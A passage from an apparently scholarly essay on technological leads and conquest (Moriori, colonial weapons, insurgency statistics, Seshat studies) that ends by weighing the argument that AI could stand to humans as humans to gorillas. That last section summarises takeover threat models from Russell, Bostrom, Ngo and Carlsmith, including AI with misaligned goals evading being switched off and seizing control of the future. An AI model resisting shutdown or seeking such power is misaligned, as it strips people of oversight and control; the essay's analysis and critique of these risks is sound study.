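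Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, and only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862. These figures imply an original population of roughly 1,700. About four-fifths of the deaths came after the first killings, from further murders, disease, harsh treatment and what the Moriori called *kongenge*, a deep despair. Some older people would have died in those years anyway, but very few children survived to replace them.

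We can't tell whether the Moriori would have won if they had fought. They outnumbered the invaders, who were weak at first, and they knew the islands. Ngāti Whātua had shown at Moremonui that people without guns could beat people who had them. But the invaders were experienced fighters, while no living Moriori had fought a war, and more shiploads of Māori might have followed the second. The invaders' weapons therefore explain only part of the outcome. Nunuku's law had kept the peace for centuries among people who all accepted it, but it gave no protection against newcomers who didn't, and who came partly because they believed the Moriori wouldn't resist.

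The British Crown annexed the islands in 1842. In the *Crown Apology* (2020), the Crown admits that it knew about the slavery at the time and failed for many years to end it. A magistrate proclaimed the Moriori free in 1863. In 1870, a land court awarded more than 97% of the main island to Māori, although most of them had already gone back to Taranaki. The court gave particular weight to conquests made before 1840, while the Moriori based their claim on long occupation and their law of peace.

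The Moriori have living descendants, and by April 2020 their settlement trust had more than 900 registered adult members. Many people believed that the Moriori died out with Tommy Solomon in 1933, a myth the Crown has apologised for helping to spread. Waatea News' *Moriori settlement passes into law* (2021) reports that Parliament approved a settlement in November 2021, which included the return of culturally and spiritually important land on the islands.

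## Industrial weapons and the empires of the nineteenth century

Māori tribes caught up with their neighbours by buying muskets from passing ships. Catching up with an industrial state was much harder, because its best weapons depended on ironworks, engine shops and machine tools that few other societies had. By the late nineteenth century, the industrial states probably had a wider technological lead over the rest of the world than any earlier group of states had.

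Daniel Headrick's *Imperialism and Technology* cites an estimate that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4% in 1914. The independent countries of the Americas cover about a fifth of the world's land, so the 1914 figure must include them as European because people of European descent governed them. European control still expanded greatly, and European powers divided almost all of Africa among themselves in about thirty years.

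### The tools of empire

Headrick asks what made this expansion possible, and the key technologies in his account are steamboats, steamships, rifles, quinine and the telegraph. Historians have usually explained the expansion by what Europeans wanted, such as converts, markets or glory, but Europeans had wanted these things before and often failed to get them. In the first half of the century, the British suffered a defeat in Afghanistan, France struggled to conquer Algeria, and repeated expeditions failed in tropical Africa.

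Sailing warships struggled to go upriver against the wind and current. Steamboats armed with cannon could do so, which allowed navies that had previously threatened only the coast to attack inland cities.

Quinine, a drug from the bark of a South American tree, made Europeans much less likely to die of malaria. About a third of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger died in 1841, mostly of fever. On the same river in 1854, William Baikie had his crew take quinine every day, and all the Europeans survived.

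A soldier loaded a musket by pushing powder and ball down the barrel, usually while standing. A breech-loading rifle took a cartridge at the rear, so a soldier could load it while lying behind cover and fire several aimed shots a minute at targets hundreds of metres away. The Maxim gun, a machine gun invented in 1884, used the recoil of each shot to load the next and could fire about 600 rounds a minute.

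In the 1830s, a letter from Britain took five months or more to reach India by sailing ship, but after 1870 a telegram could arrive the same day. A government could therefore learn of a revolt while it was still small and send troops from another colony.

Headrick says technology is necessary but not sufficient to explain these conquests. Britain had already conquered much of India without most of these tools, which he attributes more to tactics and organisation than to weapons.

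### The *Nemesis* in China

The First Opium War began in 1839, after Chinese officials seized and destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. Britain's sailing fleet could blockade Chinese ports, but the government in Beijing could survive this because most of China's trade was internal and much of it went by river and canal.

The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer built for Britain's East India Company, reached China in late 1840. It was 184 feet long but needed only about six feet of water, and it carried two large guns that could swivel. In January 1841, one of its rockets blew up a Chinese warship near the mouth of the Pearl River. The steamer then moved towards Guangzhou through side channels too shallow for ordinary warships, destroying forts and boats.

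The following year, the *Nemesis* and other steamers helped bring a British fleet up the Yangtze, towing sailing ships where the wind failed. The fleet carried about 10,000 soldiers, many of them Indian. In July 1842 they captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river, cutting the grain route to Beijing. China made peace in August, giving up Hong Kong and opening five ports to British trade.

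The Chinese had tried to copy the steamers by building warships with paddle wheels, but men had to turn the wheels by hand because nobody in China could yet build a suitable engine. Copying captured Portuguese cannon in the 1520s had been much easier.

Steam power helped Britain reach a place that was vital to the Chinese government. Britain still needed an army to capture it, and did not try to govern China.

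### Omdurman, 1898

The Battle of Omdurman was one of the most one-sided battles of colonial war. Followers of a religious leader known as the Mahdi had overthrown Egyptian rule in Sudan in the 1880s, and in 1896 Britain sent Herbert Kitchener to reconquer the country. On 2 September 1898, he faced the army of the Mahdi's successor, the Khalifa Abdallahi, outside the Mahdist capital.

British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* lists Kitchener's weapons, to which the table adds the usual estimates of the forces and losses:

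| | Kitchener's army | Mahdist army |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 25,800 | 35,000–50,000 |
| Cannon | 80, including 36 on steamers | Unknown |
| Maxim guns | 44, including 24 on steamers | None known |
| Killed | 47 or 48 | About 12,000 |
| Wounded | 382 | About 13,000 |

Estimates of the losses vary. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* gives only about 10,000 Sudanese casualties, and 434 wounded on Kitchener's side. By any of these estimates, the Mahdists lost at least twenty times as many men as Kitchener's side did.

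Winston Churchill fought at the Battle of Omdurman as a cavalry officer and described it in *The River War*. The first attackers, about 14,000 men, advanced across open ground towards Kitchener's line. They got no closer than about 800 yards to the British division, which had new magazine rifles, but came within 300 yards of Kitchener's Sudanese troops, who had older single-shot rifles. The comparison is imperfect because the troops also differed, but it suggests how much difference a few years of weapons development could make.

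Churchill thought the Khalifa's plan ingenious apart from one mistake, underestimating modern weapons. If the first attack failed, two more forces were to strike from different sides once Kitchener's men had left their defences. The two forces didn't attack together, but Churchill believed they would have lost even if they had.

Kitchener's advantage was much smaller in some parts of the battlefield. On rocky hills north of the main battle, Mahdists on foot moved faster than his camel troops and came within about 400 yards of them. They might have destroyed the whole unit if a gunboat hadn't arrived and opened fire from the river.

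Better weapons hadn't been enough in earlier campaigns in Sudan. In 1883 the Mahdi's forces destroyed an Egyptian army that had modern rifles and artillery, and in 1885 they captured Khartoum and killed its British commander, Charles Gordon. Kitchener prepared much more carefully, and his victory depended on transport and local recruits as well as firepower. He built a railway across the desert to supply his troops, and about two-thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese.

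### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a small force has to be to beat a large one. Suppose side A has *A* soldiers, each of whom puts *a* enemies out of action per minute, and side B has *B* soldiers, each of whom puts *b* enemies out of action per minute.

1. Each minute, side A loses *bB* soldiers and side B loses *aA*.
2. As a share of their numbers, the losses are *bB/A* and *aA/B*.
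3. The sides are evenly matched if these shares are equal, which means that

aA² = bB²

Fighting strength is therefore effectiveness multiplied by the square of numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets, so each of its soldiers is less likely to be hit. To match an enemy twice its size, a force needs soldiers four times as effective. If both sides' soldiers are equally effective, 1,000 can wipe out 500 and have √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, left.

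Dividing an army weakens it for the same reason. Two halves that fight one after the other have a combined strength only half that of the whole army, and four quarters that fight in turn have a quarter.

If the Khalifa had 50,000 men, Kitchener's soldiers had to be (50,000/25,800)², or about 3.8 times, as effective to match them. We can estimate their actual effectiveness from the losses, because *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout a battle that follows the law. The Mahdists' deaths and wounds reduced *B*² by 1,875 million, while those on Kitchener's side reduced *A*² by only 22 million, so his soldiers were about 85 times as effective. If the Khalifa had only 35,000 men, the ratio is about 51. In either case, Churchill was probably right that better timing wouldn't have saved the Mahdists, since it could at most have doubled or tripled their strength.

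These figures are only a rough guide, because the law assumes that every fighter can shoot at any enemy and moves on to a new target when one falls. At Omdurman, thousands of spearmen never got close enough to hurt anyone.

The law also fails when soldiers fight hand to hand. In a narrow pass, for instance, the extra men in a large army have to wait behind those in front. Strength then depends on effectiveness multiplied by numbers, not by numbers squared, so a force half the size needs soldiers only twice as good to match the larger one. Roughly the same is true when soldiers fire into a forest without seeing their enemy, because their bullets hit fewer people as the enemy's numbers fall. The formula also leaves out fear, surrender, ammunition and reinforcements.

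### Isandlwana, 1879

On 22 January 1879, about 20,000 Zulus attacked a British camp at Isandlwana, in southern Africa. The camp held some 1,800 British, colonial and African troops, with breech-loading rifles and two cannon. The Zulus had some old firearms but fought mainly with spears. They surrounded the camp and killed about 1,300 of the defenders, losing at least 1,000 of their own men.

The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had taken about half his force that morning to look for the Zulu army, and he hadn't fortified the camp. The remaining troops fought in a thin line that the Zulus could go around. They were outnumbered 11 to 1, so under the square law each defender would have had to be more than 120 times as effective as a Zulu to match them, which is more than even the estimates for Omdurman. The law stopped applying once the Zulus reached the camp, but by then rifles had lost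 most of their advantage over spears.

That evening, about 150 soldiers at Rorke's Drift, a few miles away, held off 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus until the next morning. The defenders had the same rifles but fought from behind barricades. The rifles were therefore decisive only when soldiers could keep attackers at a distance.

After the Zulu victory, Britain sent reinforcements, burned the Zulu capital that July and broke up the kingdom. Like the Spaniards in Mexico, the British could replace a lost army from overseas.

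### How Ethiopia and Japan kept their independence

Ethiopia defeated Italy with imported weapons. The emperor Menelik II spent years buying rifles from European suppliers, and Italy provided some while it hoped to make him an ally. The two countries then quarrelled over a treaty whose Italian version made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate. On 1 March 1896, about 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops attacked Menelik's army of perhaps 100,000 at Adwa, in northern Ethiopia.

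At the Battle of Adwa in 1896, most of the Ethiopian emperor Menelik's men had firearms. The Italians advanced at night in four brigades, but poor maps and mountainous country separated the brigades, and the Ethiopians fought them mostly one at a time. About 6,000 men died on the Italian side. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October but kept its neighbouring colony of Eritrea.

Japan went much further, because it learned to make modern weapons as well as buy them. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships to demand trade, and the following year the Japanese government gave in. CCCOnline's *Technology* treats this as the classic example of gunboat diplomacy. Treaties soon took away Japan's control over its tariffs.

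In 1868 rebels overthrew the Tokugawa rulers. The new Meiji government introduced conscription and a land tax payable in cash, hired foreign experts, and built arsenals and shipyards. In 1905, 52 years after Perry arrived, Japan won a war against Russia. Its battleships still came from British yards, and it paid for much of the war with loans from London and New York.

Four conditions seem to have helped both countries:

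- **Time.** Menelik had been collecting guns for years before Adwa. Japan had four decades between Perry's visit and its first major foreign war, against China in 1894.
- **A working state.** Both governments could raise taxes and bring together large armies. An imported rifle is of little use without ammunition, food and someone to organise its owner.
- **Sellers of arms.** European powers agreed in 1890 to restrict sales of modern rifles across much of Africa, but weapons kept reaching Ethiopia, particularly through French territory on the coast.
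- **Rivalry among the powers.** France had reasons to arm an opponent of Italy. Britain made an alliance with Japan in 1902 partly because both feared Russian expansion.

Such conditions are easy to find in hindsight in the countries that survived, so Egypt is a useful check. Headrick gives it as an example of a country that tried and failed to copy Western technology in the early nineteenth century. Its ruler, Muhammad Ali, had decades to work with, a strong government and French advisers, and his army defeated the Ottoman sultan's. But in 1840 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia acted together to make him give up his conquests, and the 1841 settlement limited his army to 18,000 men. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. The first three conditions weren't enough for Egypt when most of the great powers opposed it.

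Japan used its new strength to build its own empire, taking Taiwan in 1895 and annexing Korea in 1910. Ethiopia's escape was less secure because it still depended on imported arms. Italy invaded again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941.

### Why states began to lose to insurgents

Aircraft didn't restore the industrial states' advantage for long. *Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) compared 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that governments had become much less likely to win, even though their armies had far more machines. In each war, the rebels relied on guerrilla tactics, at least 1,000 people died in battle and each side suffered at least 100 casualties.

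| Government fighting the insurgents | Won before the First World War | Won after it |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 81% | 40% |
| Other states | 80% | 33% |

A government won if it defeated the rebels without making political concessions. A compromise didn't count as a victory.

Lyall and Wilson think mechanisation was a large part of the cause. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, demanded or stole most of their food from people living nearby, and in doing so learned who held power locally and who might help them. Mechanised armies need fuel and spare parts from home, assign more of their troops to vehicles, and often live on isolated bases. They therefore know less about the population and find it harder to tell insurgents from civilians. When they punish civilians by mistake, more civilians join the rebellion.

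To test this, the researchers measured mechanisation as the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in each army. In the wars after 1917, moving from the least to the most mechanised group of armies cut the estimated chance of victory by 50%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 89%, so the true effect could be small or very large. A model that used mechanisation alone barely improved the prediction of who won.

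Other changes could explain much of the decline. Insurgents who had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country reduced a government's chance of victory by 87%. Foreign occupiers did significantly worse after the First World War but not before it. Lyall and Wilson take this as support for the idea that nationalism had made foreign rule harder to maintain. They also acknowledge that using 1917 as a dividing line is a blunt way to measure a change in armies, since many other things changed around the same time.

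The size of the decline depends on which wars researchers count. *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, by Enterline and Magagnoli, looked only at foreign powers fighting insurgents and found a smaller decline, from military victory in 72% of cases before 1946 to 48% after the Second World War.

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, looks for the origins of governments' failures against insurgents in the colonial period. He challenges explanations based on the structure of government armies or on how deadly or determined insurgents are. If he is right, colonial politics may explain nineteenth-century victories better than how soldiers got their food does.

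The Iraq War provides more direct evidence against the mechanisation theory. Ryan Van Wie, a US Army officer, and Jacob Walden studied American and British units there between 2004 and 2008. They found that mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than troops on foot, perhaps because soldiers protected by armour had more time to decide whether to shoot. They also describe an armoured brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents were making close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade cleared areas with tanks, then set up 12 outposts and sent out more foot patrols, and violence steadily fell. Van Wie concludes that what commanders do with their forces matters more than how many vehicles they have.

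The case for mechanisation as the main cause of the decline is therefore weak, but it is well supported that armies with better machines could no longer reliably defeat people who avoided open battle.

### Winning battles and holding territory

Insurgents can lose nearly every battle and still win a war if they make staying too great a burden for the other side. By 1960 the French army had broken most of the Algerian rebels' forces inside the country, but France granted Algeria independence in 1962. Lyall and Wilson therefore judge wars by their political results.

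Colonial governments also needed far more people than they could send from Europe. Around 1900, about 1,000 senior British officials governed nearly 300 million people in India. They relied on Indian soldiers, clerks, police and princes, whose cooperation they couldn't have replaced with machine guns. Growing nationalist movements made that cooperation harder to get, and the Second World War left the European powers with less money and fewer troops to enforce their rule.

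Most of their empires ended within about thirty years of that war. India became independent in 1947, and Portugal gave up its large African colonies in 1974 and 1975. Sudan became independent in 1956, 58 years after Omdurman. Britain was far better armed by then than Kitchener had been, but even its nuclear weapons were no help in governing Sudan.

Headrick concludes that "power over people is often ephemeral", even when power over nature lasts. His conclusion fits India and most of Africa much better than the United States or Australia, where European settlers and their descendants came to outnumber the original inhabitants many times over. Independence from Britain left the settlers in charge, and Indigenous peoples have recovered only part of their land and self-government.

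## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The moa died out perhaps two centuries after people reached New Zealand, while Sudan became independent 58 years after the Battle of Omdurman. Both faced opponents with far better technology, so other differences must help explain why their fates differed so much.

| Losing side | The lead | Could they copy or counter it? | Disease | Winners' local allies | Winners' aim | Time taken | Fate |
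|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Cumulative culture | No | No known role | None | Food and land | Unclear, within the last 200,000 years | Depend on people for their forests |
| Large animals | Hunting skill, weapons, fire | No, though African animals may have adapted | No clear role | None | Mainly food | Two centuries (moa) to thousands of years | Most of the largest species extinct |
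| Neanderthals | Disputed, perhaps bows | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown | At least 5,000 years in Europe | Gone as a group, some DNA survives |
| European foragers | Farming | Rarely did, except in places such as wetlands | Unclear | Some intermarriage | Farmland | Over 3,000 years | Mostly replaced |
| Aztecs and Incas | Steel, horses, guns, ships | Partly, within years, but not the ships | Major | Essential | Gold, labour, tribute | 2 years (Mexico), 40 years (Peru) | Became subjects, with enormous loss of life |
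| Portugal's Asian opponents | Heavily armed ships | Guns within 1 to 15 years | Minor | Important | Trade | About 20 years | Lost ports, kept inland states |
| Māori tribes and Moriori | Muskets | Most Māori within 10 to 15 years, Moriori never | Killed many later | Some | Revenge, land, captives | About 15 years, or months on the Chathams | Death, slavery or exile, then a stalemate among Māori |
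| Colonised peoples, 19th century | Steamers, rifles, machine guns | Japan within about 50 years, few others | Quinine protected the invaders | Essential | Land, trade, power | About 30 years for most of Africa | Mostly independent by 1975, except where settlers outnumbered them |

### When a lead led to displacement

A technological lead was most decisive when the other side couldn't copy or counter it in time. This was always the case for large animals, but people could often catch up, as Ngāpuhi's rivals did within about a decade. European foragers are an exception, because they had centuries to learn farming from their neighbours but rarely did.

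The expanding side could usually replace its losses too, as the Spaniards did in Mexico and the British in Zululand. The small group of modern humans at Ranis had no reserves and died out.

Whether the losers also lost their land depended largely on what the winners wanted. Europe's first farmers and many later settlers in Australia and the United States wanted land and had little need for the people already living on it, and they displaced those people most completely. The Portuguese mainly wanted trade and left the inland states alone. The British in India needed Indian soldiers and clerks, who could eventually withdraw their cooperation. But being useful to the winners gave little protection to Indigenous workers under Spanish rule or to the mammoths that people hunted for food.

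Weapons largely decided the Battle of Omdurman and probably explain Ngāpuhi's early victories. But other advantages often mattered more: food production for Europe's first farmers, perhaps greater numbers for modern humans against the Neanderthals, and native allies and smallpox for the Spanish in Mexico.

Much of the harm was a side effect of something else the winners were doing. This was true of Mexico's first smallpox epidemic and probably of the extinction of many large animals. In the Chatham Islands, however, the invaders killed and enslaved the Moriori deliberately.

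The weaker side did best when it had time, a working state and stronger powers it could play off against each other, as Japan and Ethiopia did. Egypt had time and a working state but could not play the stronger powers off against each other. The Mapuche are an exception because they held out until the nineteenth century without a central state.

### Animals and people

Animals couldn't buy weapons, change sides or make treaties. Some species could breed faster than people killed them, and others lived where few people went, but none could influence what people decided.

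Defeated peoples had many more options than displaced species, even after complete defeat. Tlaxcalan leaders petitioned the Spanish crown for the privileges they thought they had earned. Moriori descendants obtained a settlement from the New Zealand Parliament 186 years after the invasion. These people could learn the winners' language and law, then appeal to principles the winners claimed to accept.

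Neanderthals fall between the displaced species and the displaced peoples. They made tools and had children with modern humans, so they may have been able to copy them or bargain with them, but nobody knows whether they did. Their disappearance suggests that those abilities don't guarantee survival.

### Tests on many societies

Eight cases are too few for a statistical test. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger sample to study why some societies had better military technology than others. Its data came from Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies in a standard form.

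1. The team chose 35 areas around the world, each roughly 100 km across, and identified the societies that occupied them at the start of each century. This gave 373 societies, from independent villages to empires.
2. For each society, they recorded which of 46 military technologies it used. These covered metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications, and the team combined them into one score.
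3. They then looked for conditions in one century that predicted the score in the next, after allowing for the score an area already had.

Scores rose faster when the world's population was larger, after iron and cavalry arrived, and in areas closer to the Silk Routes, the trade network across Eurasia. Societies also tended to have better weapons if they spoke a language related to that of a well-armed society. A society's own population, territory and quality of government made no detectable difference.

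The effect of world population fits a model by the economist Michael Kremer and others, in which technology improves at the rate

dT/dt = kNT

Here *T* is the level of technology, *N* is world population and *k* is a constant. More people have more ideas, and each invention makes others possible, so doubling both *N* and *T* quadruples the rate of progress. This is similar to Henrich's argument about Tasmania, applied to the whole world. But many other things grew along with world population, and Turchin and colleagues accept that one of them could be the real cause.

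The results suggest that contact with other armed societies matters more than a society's size, which fits the rapid spread of cannon in Asia and muskets in New Zealand. Arabia, for instance, had only small-scale societies in the early first millennium, but it had adopted much of Eurasia's military equipment by about the year 300, as trade with the Roman and Persian empires grew. But the study doesn't separate societies that adopted a weapon from those whose conquerors brought it, so a high score could reflect either copying or displacement.

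Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used the same databank to test 17 possible causes of large, complex states, including irrigation, trade, class conflict, religion and war. The best predictors of size and complexity were farming and military technology, especially the joint spread of iron and cavalry. Models that combined farming with trade or public works but left out war fitted the data much worse.

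For the size of a society, the team estimated this equation:

S (next century) = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C

*S* is the society's present size, on a scale where each unit means a tenfold increase in population, territory and the size of the largest city. *A* is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, and *L* is the number of years since farming began. *C* is 2 if the society has both iron and cavalry, 1 if it has one of them and 0 if it has neither.

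Having both iron and cavalry adds 0.32 to the base-10 logarithm of a society's size a century later, so it would be about twice as large (10^0.32 ≈ 2.1) as an otherwise identical society without them. An extra tonne of grain per hectare would make a society about 26% larger. The −0.04S² term slows the growth of states that are already large, so the equation predicts rapid growth that gradually levels off.

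Very large empires appeared in each major part of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry arrived. Farming took much longer to have a similar effect. The most common gap between the start of farming and the first large state was about 2,000 years, and 23% of the early farming regions had no large state before 1500.

These findings are about how states grow, and they don't show how often the better-armed side wins. Turchin and colleagues treat military technology as a measure of how much war a society faced. Better weapons may have helped rulers conquer their neighbours, or the danger of war may have led people to accept larger states and stronger governments. Either would produce the same statistical pattern.

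Two shorter examples in the same study show how much a technology's effect depends on who else gets it. Kamehameha I used Western arms to unite the Hawaiian islands soon after they became available, whereas no Māori tribe united New Zealand before its rivals had muskets too. On the Great Plains, the Comanche adopted the horses that Spaniards had brought to the Americas and controlled the southern plains in the eighteenth century, but the United States overran them in the nineteenth.

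### Problems with the Seshat databank

The Seshat team has already made one serious mistake. In 2019, members of the team reported that complex societies appeared before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Beheim, Atkinson and Bulbulia (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the team had treated the gaps as evidence that people didn't hold these beliefs. Using only the known entries reversed the result, and the team retracted the paper. It later published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, which reports that the main findings don't change significantly. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) describe the critique, retraction and republication in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*.

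The studies of war and state growth handle gaps in the data more carefully, using multiple imputation, which repeats an analysis with different plausible values for each missing entry. That doesn't help if the recorded entries are wrong. Slingerland and colleagues (2020), in *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, criticised how the researchers coded historical evidence and said the role of experts was unclear. The researchers defended their methods in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues, 2020).

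Coverage is uneven too. According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, Seshat's compilers acknowledge that its societies tend to be larger and more complex than those in comparable databases. But small societies that disappeared and left few records matter most for a study of displacement.

The Incas are also hard to fit into the 2022 study's explanation, because they built a huge empire without iron or cavalry. Turchin and colleagues point out that the Incas had llamas to carry supplies. The historian Walter Scheidel replies in *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026) that llamas do little to explain such a large and varied empire.

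The link between farming, war and large states is believable because it held up under many versions of the model, but the exact sizes of the effects deserve less confidence. Turchin and colleagues accept that predicting one century from the previous one doesn't prove what caused the change.

### Counting the expeditions that failed

Choosing cases by their outcome can make something irrelevant look like a cause. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from economics. Researchers studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that their governments all restricted trade unions, and concluded that the restrictions helped growth.

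Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how harshly they treated organised labour, then compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. Among a group of East Asian countries, the scores seemed to account for 56% of the differences in growth. In the wider sample they accounted for only 7%, and harsher countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Researchers had overlooked the slow-growing countries, which had repressed workers just as often.

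The Spanish conquests have the same problem. Counting only Cortés and Pizarro gives two successes in two attempts, but a Macmillan textbook lists several Spanish ventures in North America that failed. Calusa warriors killed Juan Ponce de León after he landed in Florida in 1521. Sickness and attacks destroyed the settlement that Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded on the Georgia coast in 1526. Narváez and de Soto followed, with the disastrous results already described. Macmillan's *Spanish Adventurers Head North* adds Francisco Vásquez de Coronado, who set out in 1540, burned towns when he failed to find riches, and went back to Mexico.

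Adding these five ventures and Alvarado's failed expedition to Quito brings the total to two successes in eight attempts, or 25%. This rate is too low, because the six additions are all failures. Counting Alvarado's invasion of Guatemala as a success raises it to three in nine, or 33%. A complete list would include other successes and failures, so none of these figures reliably estimates the true rate.

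Even poor odds can produce a few famous victories. If eight expeditions each had a 25% chance of success, independently of each other, the probability of at least two successes would be

1 − 0.75⁸ − 8 × 0.25 × 0.75⁷ = 0.63

Two spectacular conquests are therefore quite likely even if most expeditions fail. Albuquerque's record also looks less impressive with his failures included, since he captured three of the five cities he tried to take.

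Selection bias distorts estimates of how often conquest works more than it distorts evidence about how a particular conquest happened. Cortés's shortage of ammunition at Tlaxcala is good evidence that he needed allies, no matter how many other expeditions failed. But it doesn't show how likely the next small force would be to find allies.

### Why eight cases count for fewer

The cases aren't independent. Humans won in all three comparisons between species, so these are closer to one observation than to three. Pizarro learned from Cortés, and de Soto had served under Pizarro. Turchin and colleagues could account for some connections between societies by including shared languages in their model, but eight cases are too few for that kind of adjustment.

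Winners also wrote many of the accounts, and they had reasons to exaggerate the odds against them. Chroniclers of the Portuguese defence of Cochin, for example, reported odds at least 20 times worse than de Jesus estimates. Such exaggeration makes a small force with better weapons look far more powerful than it was. The losers' records can correct the winners' accounts, as the Moriori elders' list of deaths does, but the prehistoric foragers left no written records.

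The hardest problem is that several causes often arrived together. Spanish ships brought steel, horses, guns and smallpox to Mexico within about a year of each other. Comparing Mexico with the Portuguese conquests in Asia can't separate the effects of these causes, because too much else differed. A larger sample doesn't necessarily solve this. For example, iron and cavalry spread across Eurasia so closely together that Turchin and colleagues combined them into a single variable.

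## The argument that AI would stand to humans as humans stand to other species

The second species argument holds that AI systems more capable than humans could leave us in the position gorillas are in now. Boudry and Friederich trace this comparison to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

Because there are so few independent cases to support the argument, it depends heavily on why humans came to dominate other species and whether AI systems would have the same advantage over humans.

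### Russell, Bostrom, Ngo and Carlsmith

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the human line by accident. Russell asks whether people could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), but pointed out that humans, unlike the gorillas, have the advantage of making the first move. He doesn't think an off switch would be enough. In remarks from 2015 quoted by AI Impacts, he asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never switched humanity off. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a more intelligent machine would do this better than we do.

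AI Impacts breaks the reasoning into three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they have superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" appears with better cognitive abilities than ours, humans will therefore lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
3. AI will have those better abilities.

The second step combines two claims, since humans could lose control of the future without the future turning out badly. It also leaves out what the AI would want. The AI researcher Richard Ngo fills that gap in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where he gave the argument its name. He claims that unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

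1. People build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals are misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people don't want.
4. The systems gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident that AI will be more intelligent than humans and least confident that it will have large-scale goals. Even if each step is fairly likely, all four together can be unlikely. Suppose that the steps have probabilities of 90%, 60%, 70% and 80%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance of all four is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 30%. These figures are not Ngo's, but they follow his order of confidence.

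Carlsmith considers the comparison with other species far from airtight and uses it only as background in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report's main argument has six steps, from the invention of AI systems that can plan and understand power to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability and estimated about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%.

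Goals also matter in most of the pessimistic arguments people make in public. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Twelve speakers made 14 arguments in which a highly capable AI has the wrong goals and so displaces humanity. Only four speakers relied on the gap in intelligence itself, in six arguments.

### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

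AI Impacts points out that greater intelligence doesn't always lead to dominance, since elephants don't dominate moths in any obvious sense. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

These examples show that a lead in intelligence isn't enough in general. Intelligence may still have been important for humans, because its effects may change once a species is intelligent enough to accumulate knowledge. Chimpanzees and elephants both fall short of that point, so neither can build traps, farms or ships.

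A more accurate first premise would therefore be that humans dominate other species through cumulative culture, which their unusual brains made possible. This version is harder to apply to AI, because a machine that is merely cleverer than any person wouldn't automatically have the same advantage.

Developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so the systems begin with much of what people have recorded. Developers can also copy a trained system exactly, whereas a person takes about 20 years to raise and educate. If one copy discovers something useful, its developers can in principle give the discovery to all the others.

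In Henrich's model, small groups lose difficult crafts because learners copy them imperfectly. Digital copying loses nothing, so even one AI system could preserve a difficult skill. But improvement in the model comes from differences between learners, so identical copies don't improve on each other. A thousand copies of one system may all make the same mistake. To accumulate knowledge as people do, they would have to try different things and recognise which attempts worked.

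Computers have other advantages over brains. Carlsmith notes that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run about two billion cycles in that time. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) imagines a system that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that each second would give it the equivalent of more than 11 days to think.

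Such figures compare components rather than minds, and one processor cycle does much less than one neuron firing. Gaining power over the world also takes more than thinking. A faster mind would still have to wait for crops to grow, experiments to finish and factories to be built. Some of what people know, such as how to run a particular steelworks, may never have been written down. AI systems also need chips and electricity, which people currently supply.

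The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that power comes from technology, and that AI is itself a technology people can use. Humans today have much the same brains as humans 50,000 years ago, but technology has given them the power to change the climate. On this view, comparing an AI with an unaided human is misleading, because the AI's human opponents would have AI tools of their own.

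Gorillas could not acquire human technology, but people facing advanced AI might be able to use AI themselves, much as some Māori tribes caught up with their rivals by buying muskets. If AI spreads as muskets did, any single system might not stay far ahead for long.

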